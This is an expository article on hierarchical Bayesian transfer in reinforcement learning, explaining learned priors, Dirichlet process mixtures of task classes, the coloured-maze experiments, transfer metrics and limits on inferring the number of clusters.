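# Hierarchical Bayesian transfer in reinforcement learning: inferring a new environment from earlier ones

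## How can earlier environments tell an agent about a new one?

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Most algorithms treat each problem as if it were the first. In hierarchical Bayesian transfer, an agent that faces many related problems treats the environments it has met as samples from a common source, estimates what that source is like, and uses the estimate as its starting belief about the next environment. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Wilson, Fern and colleagues developed a version for agents that learn a model of each environment. They found that it sped up learning significantly after only a few environments.

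The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a distribution of rewards with mean $r(s,a)$. (Some authors use costs, which are just negative rewards.) The word "Markov" refers to an assumption: the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The best policy picks the action with the highest value $Q^*$, where

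$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent that has $P$ and $r$ can solve this equation by computation alone, without trying anything. Learning comes in because the agent doesn't have them.

Wilson and colleagues give the agent a sequence of MDPs, $M_1, M_2, \dots$, each drawn independently from a fixed distribution that the agent does not know. Each MDP is called a task, and the distribution is called the task distribution. In the simplest case the tasks share their states and actions and differ in $P$ and $r$. The goal is to reach a good policy in each new task with as little experience as possible.

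It is a strong assumption that environments are drawn independently from a fixed source. It rules out a world that drifts, or a teacher who arranges the tasks from easy to hard. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, describe a wider field whose most general formulation allows every part of the environment to change at every step. Under that formulation, an agent has no particular reason to think that the past is informative, but it does have one if the source is fixed.

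### Starting over, and pooling everything

Wilson and colleagues illustrate the problem with prospecting for gold. A prospector moves from site to site and wants to find the gold at each new one without surveying the whole area. The two obvious ways to do this both have flaws, illustrated below with invented numbers.

One option is to start over at every site. The tenth site then takes as much surveying as the first, even if the gold at all nine earlier sites was beside dark rock.

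The other is to pool all the data into one model. Suppose that at half of all sites 80% of the dark-rock squares hold gold, and at the other half only 5% do. The pooled model estimates 42.5%, which is wrong at every site. It also changes slowly. After 1,000 squares from earlier sites, ten digs at a new site that all turn up gold raise the estimate only to 43%, because the model treats them as ten more squares from one big site. An agent that allowed for two kinds of site would be over 99% sure which kind it was on after two digs that turned up gold.

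Both methods fix in advance how much environments differ. Starting over assumes that they have nothing in common, and pooling assumes that they are identical. *Learning Dynamical Systems from Multiple Sparse Datasets* (Brugnara, Multerer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about physical systems: neither extreme fits most collections, so the variability between systems has to be estimated from the data. The main idea of hierarchical Bayesian transfer is that an agent can likewise use its earlier tasks to estimate how much to rely on past experience in a new one.

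### Bayes' rule inside one environment

Before the second level of inference, the first. A Bayesian agent keeps a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in. The distribution before it has seen any data from the task is the prior, and the distribution afterwards is the posterior. Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, a paper that dates from 1999, give the update for a single step. The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in $s'$. Then

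$$p(M \mid \text{old data}, s,a,r,s') \;\propto\; P(s' \mid s,a,M)\; P(r \mid s,a,M)\; p(M \mid \text{old data}).$$

The update shifts probability toward MDPs under which the step was likely. The agent's reason for choosing $a$ doesn't affect the update, because the choice depended on the old data and not on which $M$ is true.

There are infinitely many possible MDPs, so this needs some help to be computable. Dearden and colleagues assume that the agent's beliefs about each state-action pair are independent of its beliefs about every other pair, and they show that the independence survives any amount of updating. One huge inference problem becomes many small ones. For transitions, each small problem has a convenient solution in the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probabilities that a list of positive numbers $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_L$ describes, one for each possible next state.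 After $N_i$ visits to state $i$, the posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution, with $\alpha_i + N_i$ in place of $\alpha_i$, and the predicted probability of landing in $i$ next is

$$\frac{\alpha_i + N_i}{\sum_j (\alpha_j + N_j)}.$$

So the whole update consists of adding one to a count. The $\alpha$s behave like imaginary visits from before the agent arrived.

Rewards are usually real numbers, and a Gaussian belief suits them. If the prior for the mean reward has mean $m$ and variance $v$, and the agent has seen $n$ rewards with average $\bar r$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior has

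$$\text{mean} = \frac{m/v + n\bar r/\sigma^2}{1/v + n/\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{1/v + n/\sigma^2}.$$

The estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean and the data, in which the prior counts for as much as $\sigma^2/v$ observations. That ratio does a lot of work below. (Here $\sigma^2$ is known. If it isn't, it needs a prior too, and Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a careless choice can drive the estimated noise to zero.)

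As Dearden and colleagues point out, all this takes about as much computation as keeping a single best estimate of the model, and it also gives the agent a measure of its uncertainty. But the prior has to come from elsewhere, and the choice of prior matters more than one might expect.

Suppose a maze has 100 squares and an action always leads to the same neighbouring square. An agent that sets every $\alpha_i$ to 1 starts by giving each square a 1% chance. After ten tries, it gives the correct square a probability of only 10%, and it needs 890 tries to reach 90%. An agent that sets every $\alpha_i$ to 0.01 also starts at 1% for each square, but it passes 90% after nine tries. The two priors make identical initial predictions and differ only in strength, but the stronger one requires 881 more tries for every action in every square.

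Dearden and colleagues addressed this problem with a different prior, the sparse multinomial, which assumes that only a few next states are possible. That assumption is sensible for most mazes but bad for an environment where an action can send the agent to almost any state. Within a single task, an agent can only find out which kind of environment it is in by gathering the experience that the prior was supposed to save.

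Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call the need for a prior a "perceived limitation" of Bayesian reinforcement learning. They answer that any method for large problems needs some way to avoid being misled by a few data points, and that a prior is one such way. The argument is fair, but it leaves open how to set the prior's parameters. They also name priors based on observed data as a promising direction, and a sequence of related tasks is a natural source of such data.

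### A second level of inference

Each task $k$ is defined by unknown numbers $\theta_k$ (its transition probabilities and mean rewards), and $D_k$ is the agent's data from that task. A hierarchical Bayesian model adds one more unknown, $\phi$, which describes the task distribution. For the mean reward of one kind of square, $\phi$ might hold two numbers, the average across mazes and the spread around it. In this model, $\phi$ is drawn once from a prior $p(\phi)$, and $\theta_k$ is then drawn from $p(\theta \mid \phi)$ for each task. The task generates the data $D_k$ as the agent acts.

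Running this story backwards gives two updates. Within a task, for a given $\phi$, the agent applies Bayes' rule as before:

$$p(\theta_k \mid D_k, \phi) \;\propto\; p(D_k \mid \theta_k)\, p(\theta_k \mid \phi).$$

Across tasks, it updates its belief about $\phi$:

$$p(\phi \mid D_1,\dots,D_k) \;\propto\; p(\phi \mid D_1,\dots,D_{k-1}) \int p(D_k \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \phi)\, d\theta.$$

The integral is the probability that a given $\phi$ assigned to task $k$'s data before the agent knew anything else about the task. Values of $\phi$ that would have made good priors for task $k$ gain weight. Those that would have made poor ones lose it, including those that were too vague, since a vague prior spreads its probability over many outcomes that never happened. For task $k+1$ the agent averages over what remains uncertain:

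$$p(\theta_{k+1} \mid D_1,\dots,D_k) = \int p(\theta_{k+1} \mid \phi)\, p(\phi \mid D_1,\dots,D_k)\, d\phi.$$

This is the learned prior. Brugnara and colleagues define it in exactly this way and use the same name.

Somebody still has to choose a prior, $p(\phi)$, one level up. But the agent needs extra experience to make up for a vague $p(\phi)$ only once per sequence, whereas before it had to make up for a vague prior in every task. Each finished task makes the choice of $p(\phi)$ matter less, so it matters most when the agent has seen only a handful of tasks, as the example below shows.

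The idea predates its use in reinforcement learning. According to *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), cognitive scientists have widely used hierarchical Bayesian models to describe how people learn to learn, and they call the general beliefs at the upper level over-hypotheses. An example is "actions in mazes have few possible outcomes". An agent with this over-hypothesis would choose the small $\alpha$s above without a programmer's help.

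An experiment by Brugnara and colleagues shows how a learned prior can improve predictions when data are scarce. They simulated 50 systems that each settle exponentially toward a steady value $d$ with time constant $\tau$. Across systems, $\tau$ varied only between 0.9 and 1.1, while $d$ varied between 0.5 and 2. They kept two noisy measurements for 48 of the systems and just one for the other two. One measurement can't determine two unknowns, so under a weak prior ($\tau$ anywhere from 0.1 to 6, $d$ from −6 to 6) the predictions for those two systems were very uncertain. With the hierarchical model, they were about as good as predictions from the true distribution of $\tau$ and $d$. The model had learned from the other systems that $\tau$ is always close to 1, so it could use the single measurement to estimate $d$. The experiment didn't involve choosing actions, and the simulated systems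 all came from one simple distribution, so it is evidence about the inference and not about reinforcement learning as a whole.

### A worked example: red squares

For example, an agent has thoroughly learned four mazes, where stepping on a red square brought mean rewards of −1.8, −2.2, −2.0 and −1.6. It now enters a fifth maze that also has red squares.

The four means average −1.9, and their sample variance is 0.067. Suppose the agent ignores the uncertainty in these two numbers and uses a Gaussian with that mean and variance as its prior in a fifth maze, where the noise in a single reward has variance 1. If it steps on a red square and receives −1.0, its estimate of the mean reward becomes −1.84. With the vague prior $N(0, 100)$, which has mean 0 and variance 100, the estimate would be −0.99, almost equal to the one noisy reward. The learned prior carries as much weight as $1/0.067 \approx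 15$ observations. If the fifth maze resembles the others, the agent avoids about fifteen steps onto red squares, each of which would lose it about two points.

This agent found the best single value of $\phi$ and treated it as certain. This is a plug-in estimate, and statisticians call the general approach empirical Bayes. But four mazes don't determine $\phi$ exactly. The average of −1.9 has its own error, with variance $0.067/4 = 0.017$. Allowing for that error raises the variance of the prior to 0.083, which makes the prior equivalent to 12 observations instead of 15.

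That is still not full inference, because the spread of 0.067 is also estimated from only four numbers. Under the standard uninformative prior for an unknown mean and variance (a density proportional to one over the variance), the learned prior becomes a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom instead of a Gaussian. It has the same centre, a variance of 0.25 and much heavier tails.

To see why the tails matter, suppose red squares in the fifth maze are good, with a mean reward of +2. The table shows the agent's estimate in the ordinary maze and in this unusual one.

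| Prior for the mean reward of red squares | After one reward of −1.0 | After 5 rewards averaging +2 | After 15 rewards averaging +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, $N(0, 100)$ | −0.99 | +2.00 | +2.00 |
| Plug-in, variance 0.067 | −1.84 | −0.93 | +0.05 |
| Uncertain average, variance 0.083 | −1.83 | −0.75 | +0.27 |
| Full inference, Student t | −1.78 | +1.8 | +1.9 |

With the plug-in prior, the estimate stays negative until about the 15th observation and takes 102 observations to come within half a point of the true mean. A mean of +2 lies fifteen standard deviations from the centre of that prior, so luck remains the better explanation for the high rewards for a long time. The t distribution gives such a maze a small but non-negligible probability, and two rewards averaging +2 raise the estimate to about +1.4. In the ordinary maze, the two methods hardly differ.

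In general, full inference does little harm when the new task is typical and helps a great deal when it isn't. But it takes more computation. Brugnara and colleagues had to draw 10,000 samples from the joint posterior for their 50 simple systems. The gap between the methods also closes as tasks accumulate, because after a hundred mazes the agent is nearly certain of both the average and the spread. Neither method lets the agent conclude that the new maze is of a different kind from the old ones, which would require a mixture of several priors.

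The table assumes that the agent keeps stepping on red squares. But an agent that always does what looks best will avoid them as long as its estimate is negative, so it may never collect the fifteen observations needed to make that estimate positive. One simple way to avoid this problem is posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling. The agent draws one possible environment at random from its posterior, works out the best policy for that environment, follows it for a while, and then draws again with the new data included. It therefore tries each option about as often as that option seems likely to be the best. Earlier work had applied posterior sampling to one task at a time. *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) combines it with a prior that the agent learns across tasks.

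Posterior sampling can't help an agent whose prior has effectively ruled out the truth. Before the first step in the fifth maze, red squares have a positive mean in half of all draws from the vague prior. The same is true of about one draw in 280 from the Student t prior, and less than one in 40 billion from the Gaussian prior with variance 0.083.

Negative transfer occurs when earlier experience makes learning a new task slower or worse than it would have been without that experience. It can happen even without an explicit prior. In *Reset & Distill* (2024), neural networks learned simulated robot tasks one after another, and their success rate at pushing an object past a wall was well below that of a network that learned the same task from scratch. Weights shaped by an earlier task are a starting point for learning, as a prior is, although they can't be read as a mean and a variance. A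 prior, good or bad, matters less as data from the new task accumulate. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) compares predictors with and without access to data from related tasks and finds that an accurate prior helps most when there is little data from the new task. The predictor without that access eventually catches up.

### Measuring transfer

So far "faster" has meant several things, which *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) separates. The simplest measure is the jumpstart, the gain in the first episode (one run from start to finish). In the red-square example, an agent whose first route would have crossed five red squares saves about 9.5 points by going around. The jumpstart is easy to measure, but it reflects only what the agent already knows, not how it learns afterwards. The time to a good policy includes that learning, because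 it counts the steps the agent takes to reach a chosen level of performance. However, the level is somewhat arbitrary, and choosing a different one can change the size of the benefit.

Taylor and Stone also consider final performance, which is often the same with and without transfer, and the total reward over the whole of training. The gain in total reward can be divided by what a learner without transfer earns, but the resulting ratio depends on where the zero of the reward scale lies. With totals of 1,000 and 500, the ratio is 1.0. If both learners receive one extra point per episode over 500 episodes, the ratio drops to 0.5, although the task hasn't changed. Taylor and Stone recommend reporting several measures together, and I think that's right, because a method can easily win on one and lose on another. In an odd maze, an agent with a strong prior does badly on every measure except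 final performance, which recovers only if the agent keeps exploring.

Research on long sequences of tasks has its own vocabulary. Forward transfer is the effect of earlier tasks on learning a later one. Pan and colleagues define it through the area under the learning curve, that is, average performance during training on a scale from 0 to 1. If the area is $A_i$ for the agent with a history and $A_i^{b}$ for one that starts fresh on task $i$, then

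$$FT_i = \frac{A_i - A_i^{b}}{1 - A_i^{b}}.$$

A rise from 0.5 to 0.8 scores 0.6, meaning the agent made 60% of the possible improvement. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 is the same size but scores −3, so one case of negative transfer on an easy task can outweigh several successes in the average.

Some authors use "forward transfer" for performance on a task before any training on it, which is closer to the jumpstart, and Pan and colleagues warn against confusing the two. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction. It defines forward transfer as what the past contributes to learning the current task from a fixed amount of data, and it lists headroom among the conditions for any transfer. If an agent can learn a task quickly from that task's data alone, even a perfect prior adds little.

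Taylor and Stone find that most transfer methods don't count the time the agent spent on the earlier tasks. If a designer invents practice tasks just to prepare the agent for a hard one, leaving out that time makes the method look more efficient than it is. In Wilson and colleagues' setting, the agent had to solve the earlier tasks anyway, so learning the prior adds almost no time.

Backward transfer is the effect of later tasks on performance in earlier ones. It is often negative for a neural network that overwrites its weights, and much continual learning research tries to prevent this. A hierarchical Bayesian agent avoids such overwriting if it stores its data or a separate posterior for every task. Its performance on old tasks can even improve, because a better estimate of $\phi$ sharpens its beliefs about tasks where it had little data. Brugnara and colleagues infer all 50 of their systems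 jointly, so each estimate draws on the other 49. Wilson and colleagues, however, use earlier tasks only to speed up learning on the next one. Pan and colleagues use the term "lifelong adaptation" for the setting in which only performance on new tasks counts. The relevant measures there are the jumpstart, the time to a good policy and forward transfer.

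## How does an agent infer what kind of environment it is in, and notice a new kind?

An agent with a single prior for all environments treats an unusual one as an extreme case of the familiar kind, and it may need about a hundred observations to revise that belief. Wilson and colleagues address this by sorting environments into classes. Their agent keeps a separate prior for each class and reserves some probability for a class it has never encountered. In a new environment, it uses the same data to infer both which class the environment belongs to and what this particular member of the class is like.

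### Classes, class parameters and MDPs

The model has three levels. At the top, each task $k$ has a label $z_k$ that identifies its class. In the middle, each class $c$ has parameters $\phi_c$ that describe the range of MDPs in the class. At the bottom, each task $k$ has parameters $\theta_k$ that define its MDP. In a maze where each colour of square has a penalty, $\phi_c$ could hold the mean and spread of each colour's penalty in class $c$, while $\theta_k$ holds the exact penalties in maze $k$.

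As a recipe for generating tasks, the lower two levels look like this:

$$\phi_c \sim G_0, \qquad \theta_k \sim p(\theta \mid \phi_{z_k}).$$

The sign $\sim$ stands for a random draw, and the base distribution $G_0$ contains the agent's expectations about classes it hasn't seen yet. The agent observes only the states and rewards that $\theta_k$ produces as it acts, not any of these quantities directly.

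Mazes in the same class are similar but not identical, so an agent that knows the class must still learn the particular maze, though it starts from a narrow prior instead of a vague one. If the mazes in a class were all identical, the agent would have nothing left to learn after recognising the class. Knowing the class helps less as its mazes vary more, and hardly helps at all when they differ nearly as much as mazes in general do.

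### The probability of a new class

The recipe still needs a rule for the labels. A designer could fix the number of classes at some $K$, but there is rarely a good reason to pick one number over another. Neal (2000), in *Markov Chain Sampling Methods for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models*, shows what happens as $K$ grows without limit. Start with $K$ classes whose unknown proportions have a Dirichlet prior with total weight $\alpha$, split evenly. If $n_c$ of the first $k$ tasks belong to class $c$, the next task belongs to it with probability

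$$\frac{n_c + \alpha/K}{k + \alpha}.$$

This is the formula for predicting the next state from Dirichlet counts, with classes in place of states. Each class starts with a prior count of $\alpha/K$, and every task in it adds one.

Take $K = 100$ and $\alpha = 1$, and suppose that six of ten earlier tasks are in class A and four in class B. The next task is in A with probability 6.01/11 and in B with probability 4.01/11. Each of the 98 empty classes gets only 0.01/11, but together they get 0.98/11, or about 9%. As $K$ goes to infinity, the share of any particular empty class vanishes and their total doesn't:

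$$P(\text{existing class } c) = \frac{n_c}{k+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{new class}) = \frac{\alpha}{k+\alpha}.$$

In a Dirichlet process, the probability that the next task belongs to an existing class is proportional to the number of tasks already in that class, and the probability that it belongs to a new class is proportional to the concentration parameter $\alpha$. Statisticians also call this rule the Chinese restaurant process, after a story in which arriving customers prefer crowded tables but sometimes sit at an empty one.

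The rule has a few consequences for an agent. Any two tasks share a class with probability $1/(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha = 1$ amounts to an even bet. The chance of a new class shrinks as tasks accumulate, from 9% after ten tasks to 1% after a hundred, but never reaches zero. The expected number of classes among $n$ tasks is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{\alpha}{i+\alpha},$$

which grows roughly as $\alpha \log n$. With $\alpha = 1$, that gives 2.9 classes among 10 tasks, 5.2 among 100 and 7.5 among 1,000. The choice of $\alpha$ therefore makes a real difference at the start. Among 16 tasks, the agent expects 1.3 classes if $\alpha$ is 0.1 and 7.6 if it is 5.

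The order of the tasks doesn't affect the probability of a grouping. This fits the assumption that tasks are drawn independently from a fixed source, but it also means the agent can't use order to predict the next task's class. If it has just seen five class B tasks in a row, it has no more reason to expect another than if those five had been scattered through its history.

### Assigning one task

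When data $D$ arrive from a new task, the agent multiplies these prior probabilities by the likelihood of the data under each class:

$$P(z = c \mid D) \;\propto\; n_c \int p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \phi_c)\, d\theta,$$

$$P(z = \text{new} \mid D) \;\propto\; \alpha \iint p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \phi)\, G_0(\phi)\, d\theta\, d\phi.$$

For an existing class, the integral averages over the MDPs the class might contain. For a new class, the agent must also average over the possible class parameters, because it has seen no members.

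The table continues the example with six tasks in A, four in B and $\alpha = 1$. The likelihoods are invented.

| | Class A | Class B | New class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Likelihood of the data from maze 1 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Posterior for maze 1 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood of the data from maze 2 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.05 |
| Posterior for maze 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.999 |

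In maze 1, class B is the most probable even though A is the larger class, because the data are fifteen times as probable under B as under A. The data are also more probable under a new class than under A, but a new class has only a sixth of A's prior probability, so it remains less probable than A. In maze 2, the likelihood under a new class is still only 0.05, but that is thousands of times the likelihood under A or B, so the agent is over 99% sure that the maze belongs to a new class.

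The value of $\alpha$ matters mostly when the evidence is ambiguous. In maze 1, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 10 increases the probability of a new class from 0.4% to 27%. In maze 2, that probability is above 99% for either value.

A long history of tasks in class A only slightly delays the agent's recognition of a new class. Suppose each observation is, on average, twice as likely under a new class as under A. The agent then needs ten observations to favour the new class over A by 99 to 1 if it has seen six earlier tasks in A, and thirteen if it has seen sixty.

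The base distribution $G_0$ can do more damage than $\alpha$. If $G_0$ is too wide, the agent will keep trying to explain an unfamiliar maze as an odd member of a familiar class. This is the usual penalty of a vague prior. Widening $G_0$ tenfold divides the likelihood of the data under a new class by about ten for each parameter that the data determine. In a maze with eight colour costs, the factor is about $10^8$, and the agent needs another 27 observations of the kind just described to make up for it.

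With reasonable settings, though, the mixture solves the problem of the maze with good red squares. In one example, the four earlier mazes form one class (average −1.9, variance 0.083), a new class has the vague prior $N(0,100)$, and $\alpha$ is 1. A single reward of +2 then makes the agent 97% sure that the fifth maze is of a new kind.

### Regrouping the old tasks

The agent also has to infer the classes themselves, which we have so far taken as given. A grouping that looked right after five tasks may look wrong after ten. For example, two mazes that seemed to belong to the same class can turn out to be the first members of two different classes. Wilson and colleagues' agent therefore reconsiders the whole grouping between tasks.

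There are more than ten billion ways to group 16 tasks, so the agent can't check them all. Neal describes exact computation as infeasible for more than a few observations. The 2007 agent instead uses a method from his article, a form of Gibbs sampling, in which a program repeatedly redraws one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. After enough rounds, the program visits each grouping about as often as its posterior probability warrants.

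One round goes as follows:

1. Take task $i$ out of its class. If it was the only member, keep that class's parameters as a candidate for a new class.
2. Draw further candidates from $G_0$ until there are $m$ of them. These are the auxiliary classes.
3. Put the task into an existing class with probability proportional to $n_c\, p(\theta_i \mid \phi_c)$, where $n_c$ leaves out task $i$, or into an auxiliary class with probability proportional to $(\alpha/m)\, p(\theta_i \mid \phi)$.
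4. Discard every class that is now empty, and go on to the next task.
5. When all tasks have had a turn, redraw each $\phi_c$ given the current members of class $c$.

With ten tasks, six in class A and four in class B, removing one task from A leaves five there and four in B. If $m = 3$, the removed task's probabilities before accounting for the likelihoods are 5/10 for A, 4/10 for B and 1/30 for each of the three auxiliary classes.

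The auxiliary classes avoid the integral needed to compute the exact probability of a new class. That integral is an average over everything $G_0$ allows, and it has a simple formula only for convenient pairs of distributions. Neal explains that estimating the average from a few fresh draws works badly because usually none of them suits the task. New classes therefore form too rarely, and when a good one does form, the next round is likely to discard it. Keeping the present parameters among the candidates (step 1) fixes this. The sampler is then exact for any $m$, even $m = 1$. More candidates make each move more likely to find a good class but take more computation to evaluate.

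The sampler is exact only in the long run, and it can get stuck because it moves tasks one at a time. If a class mixes two kinds of maze, the first maze to leave has to form a class alone. That step may be improbable even when the complete split would be much better than the current grouping. For this reason, Neal mentions a more complex method by Green and Richardson that splits and merges whole classes. The problem is probably minor in a sequence of 16 well-separated tasks.

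A full regrouping also requires the agent to keep an estimate of every past task and go through them all again. Some later methods instead process tasks in the order they arrive. *Lifelong Incremental Reinforcement Learning with Online Bayesian Inference* (2020) uses the same assignment rule but identifies each environment in sequence, starting a new cluster when the evidence supports one. *A Dirichlet Process Mixture of Robust Task Models* (2022) also lets the set of task clusters grow over time, and *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the Dirichlet process to the hidden task representations of a meta-learning system. Deciding in sequence takes less computation, but an early wrong assignment can permanently distort a class unless the method revisits earlier decisions.

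### Acting before the class is certain

While the agent is inside a task, it leaves the learned classes alone. The parameters $\phi_c$ and the class sizes stay fixed, and together they form the prior for the new task:

$$p(\theta) = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{k+\alpha}\, p(\theta \mid \phi_c) + \frac{\alpha}{k+\alpha} \int p(\theta \mid \phi)\, G_0(\phi)\, d\phi.$$

The agent then repeats a loop until the task is over:

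1. Sample several possible MDPs from the posterior, given this prior and the data so far.
2. Keep the most probable one.
3. Solve it, which gives the best policy for an environment of exactly that kind.
4. Follow the policy for $k$ steps, and add what happened to the data. (This $k$ is a setting of the algorithm and has nothing to do with the numbering of tasks.)

The agent can generate the samples in step 1 by alternately drawing a class given its current guess at the MDP and an MDP given the class and the data. In each sampled MDP, colours the agent has already stepped on get costs close to those it observed, while the others get costs typical of the sampled class. Most of the saving comes from the colours it hasn't stepped on, because a few steps on red and blue squares can reveal the class, which then provides estimates for the other six colours.

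If the sample belongs to a new class, the estimates for untried colours come from $G_0$ and are nearly uninformative. The agent is then in roughly the same position as one with no earlier tasks, except that it has used some steps to discover that the class is new.

In step 2, the agent chooses the most probable of several draws, whereas ordinary posterior sampling would act on a single random draw. The agent therefore explores less, and whether that helps depends on how good the prior is.

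When the task ends, the agent adds its estimate of the finished MDP to its collection and regroups the collection into classes. A maze that the agent handled as new becomes the first member of a class, and the next maze like it will be easier. With $\alpha = 1$, a class with one member has the same prior probability as a class never seen before, but it makes much sharper predictions.

### The coloured mazes

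Wilson and colleagues tested the method in simulated mazes where the colours of the squares determine the penalty for a route. Their first experiment used mazes of 15 by 15 squares with eight colours, drawn from four classes. They trained the agent on a number of mazes, then measured how fast it learned in 50 test mazes. After 16 training mazes, it reached a good policy in about 100 steps, while an agent that started from scratch needed more than 2,500.

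That is a factor of at least 25. On a map of 225 squares, 2,500 steps are enough to visit every square eleven times, while 100 steps can't reach half of them. So the experienced agent must have drawn conclusions about squares it had never entered, which is what the class parameters are for.

The experiment provides less evidence about how well the agent notices a new kind of maze. If the four classes were equally common, there is a 96% chance that the 16 training tasks included all of them, with about four examples each. After those tasks, the agent was mostly recognising classes it already knew. It added new classes earlier in training, but its learning speed during that period reflects the combined effects of recognising known classes, discovering new ones and estimating each class better. A sharper test would train the agent on three classes and then give it a maze from the fourth.

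In the second experiment, the maps were larger, 20 by 20 and 30 by 30, and the agent didn't know where the goal was. Wilson and colleagues measured the reward in the first episode, which the transfer literature calls jumpstart. This measure suits a task where the main difficulty is finding something once. An agent that searches in random order inspects an average of 200 squares on a 20-by-20 map before it finds the goal, and 450 on a 30-by-30 map. If a learned prior could confine the goal to an eighth of the squares, the averages would drop to about 25 and 56. (These figures ignore the steps spent walking between squares, which make a poor search even worse.) After the first episode the agent knows where the goal is, and an experienced agent and a beginner may do equally well, so averaging over many episodes would hide most of the prior's benefit.

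Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) returned to the coloured maze in a follow-up, *Transfer Learning in Sequential Decision Problems*, and added a complex real-time strategy game. They found significantly faster learning there too, provided the tasks are hierarchically related.

### How favourable were the conditions?

The maze experiments tested the agent under very favourable conditions. The mazes came from the same sort of model that the agent assumed, in which tasks are drawn independently from a set of classes. The experiments therefore show that the inference works when its assumptions hold. They can't show how often a sequence of practical problems falls into classes, or what happens when differences between problems are gradual. The strategy game provides some evidence on these questions, but it is only one game.

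The agent also knew the deterministic transitions in advance and had to learn only the costs or the goal, which makes the learning problem far smaller. An unrestricted transition model for 225 squares and four moves has about 200,000 free probabilities, and no agent could estimate a class distribution over that many numbers from 16 mazes. The general framework allows for unknown transitions, but it would need a compact description of them.

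The designers supplied the colours, which reduce the costs on a map of 225 squares to a handful of numbers that mean the same thing on every map. Without the colours, nothing the agent learned about a square in one maze would apply to the same position in the next. Much of the factor of 25 may therefore depend on the choice of features, which the agent didn't have to learn.

Another weakness is that the agent discards information about its uncertainty whenever it passes estimates between the levels. It sends a single estimate of each finished MDP up to the class level, and a single set of classes back down as the prior. Suppose the penalty for red squares varies between mazes of a class with variance 1, and the agent's measurement of it in each maze has an error with variance 1 too. The most probable penalty is then halfway between the measurement and the class average, so these estimates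 have a variance of only 0.5 across mazes. If the class level treats them as exact, it will underestimate the variance of the class by half and give the next maze a prior that is too narrow.

The effect is worst for squares that the agent avoids. If it believes that red squares carry a penalty, it stays off them, and its final estimate for red is little more than its prior. The class level then counts this estimate as evidence from another maze in which red carried a penalty. After ten such mazes, the agent would be very confident on the basis of almost no data. Joint inference over all tasks avoids this because a maze without observations of red leaves the belief about red unchanged. The harm was evidently small in the coloured mazes, but the agent there only faced tasks from classes that stayed the same.

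Computation also limits the method, because the agent solves a complete MDP after every resampling. With four moves, each sweep of the calculation updates 900 values on a 15-by-15 map and 3,600 on a 30-by-30 map, which is trivial for a computer. But the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary in an environment, and an agent that replans every ten steps has to repeat the whole calculation each time. A larger $k$ reduces computation, but the agent then acts longer on an outdated guess.

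### Can the agent trust the number of classes?

Infinite mixtures learn the number of classes automatically, which Wilson and colleagues present as an advantage, but statisticians have since shown that this number is less reliable than it seems.

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, study a Dirichlet process mixture of Gaussians of the right width, with $\alpha = 1$, when all the data come from one Gaussian. They prove that the posterior probability of a single cluster goes to zero as data accumulate, even though one cluster is correct. Their proof also implies that if every observation is exactly 0, this probability stays below 74% however many observations there are.

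The assignment rule explains most of this, because it gives a high prior probability to groupings with very small classes. When $\alpha = 1$, ten tasks in a single class have a prior probability of 1/10. A grouping that puts one particular task by itself and the other nine together has a probability of only 1/90, but any of the ten tasks could be the one left out, so these groupings have a total probability of 1/9, slightly more than the single class. All the ways to split the tasks into two classes of five have a total prior probability of only 2%. The data do little to correct the preference for very small classes, because a class of its own fits a single task about as well as the shared class does.

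In *Inconsistency of Pitman–Yor Process Mixtures for the Number of Components* (2014), Miller and Harrison proved that the problem is general. With $\alpha$ fixed, the posterior does not converge to the true number of classes, whatever that number is, for Gaussian classes and for nearly all discrete ones. In *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022), Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues extended the result to further priors of the same family. The theorems apply as the amount of data grows without limit, but Miller and Harrison's simulations also produced too many clusters in small samples.

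They don't regard this as a defect of the Dirichlet process, which estimates the overall distribution of the data very well. They think people misapply it when they use it to infer the number of clusters. Population geneticists have done this to decide how many distinct populations a species has, for example among 216 impalas from southern Africa, so a wrong count gives them a wrong answer. A wrong count matters less to a reinforcement learning agent, which needs good predictions about the next maze. If the agent has split one class into a large part and a small one with similar parameters, its predictions barely change. However, the parameters of a class with a single member are poorly estimated.

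The extra classes also stay small. In *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures*, Ascolani (2026) proved that, for data from $K$ true classes, the number of clusters keeps growing like $\log n$ if $\alpha$ is fixed and large enough, but the share of observations outside the first $K$ components of the mixture shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. With enough tasks, the agent therefore has $K$ large classes that match the true ones and some tiny ones. The proof requires that the classes have a known shape and differ only in location, and an agent that also estimates the variation within each class has a harder problem. The result is also asymptotic, and an agent with 16 tasks is far from the limit.

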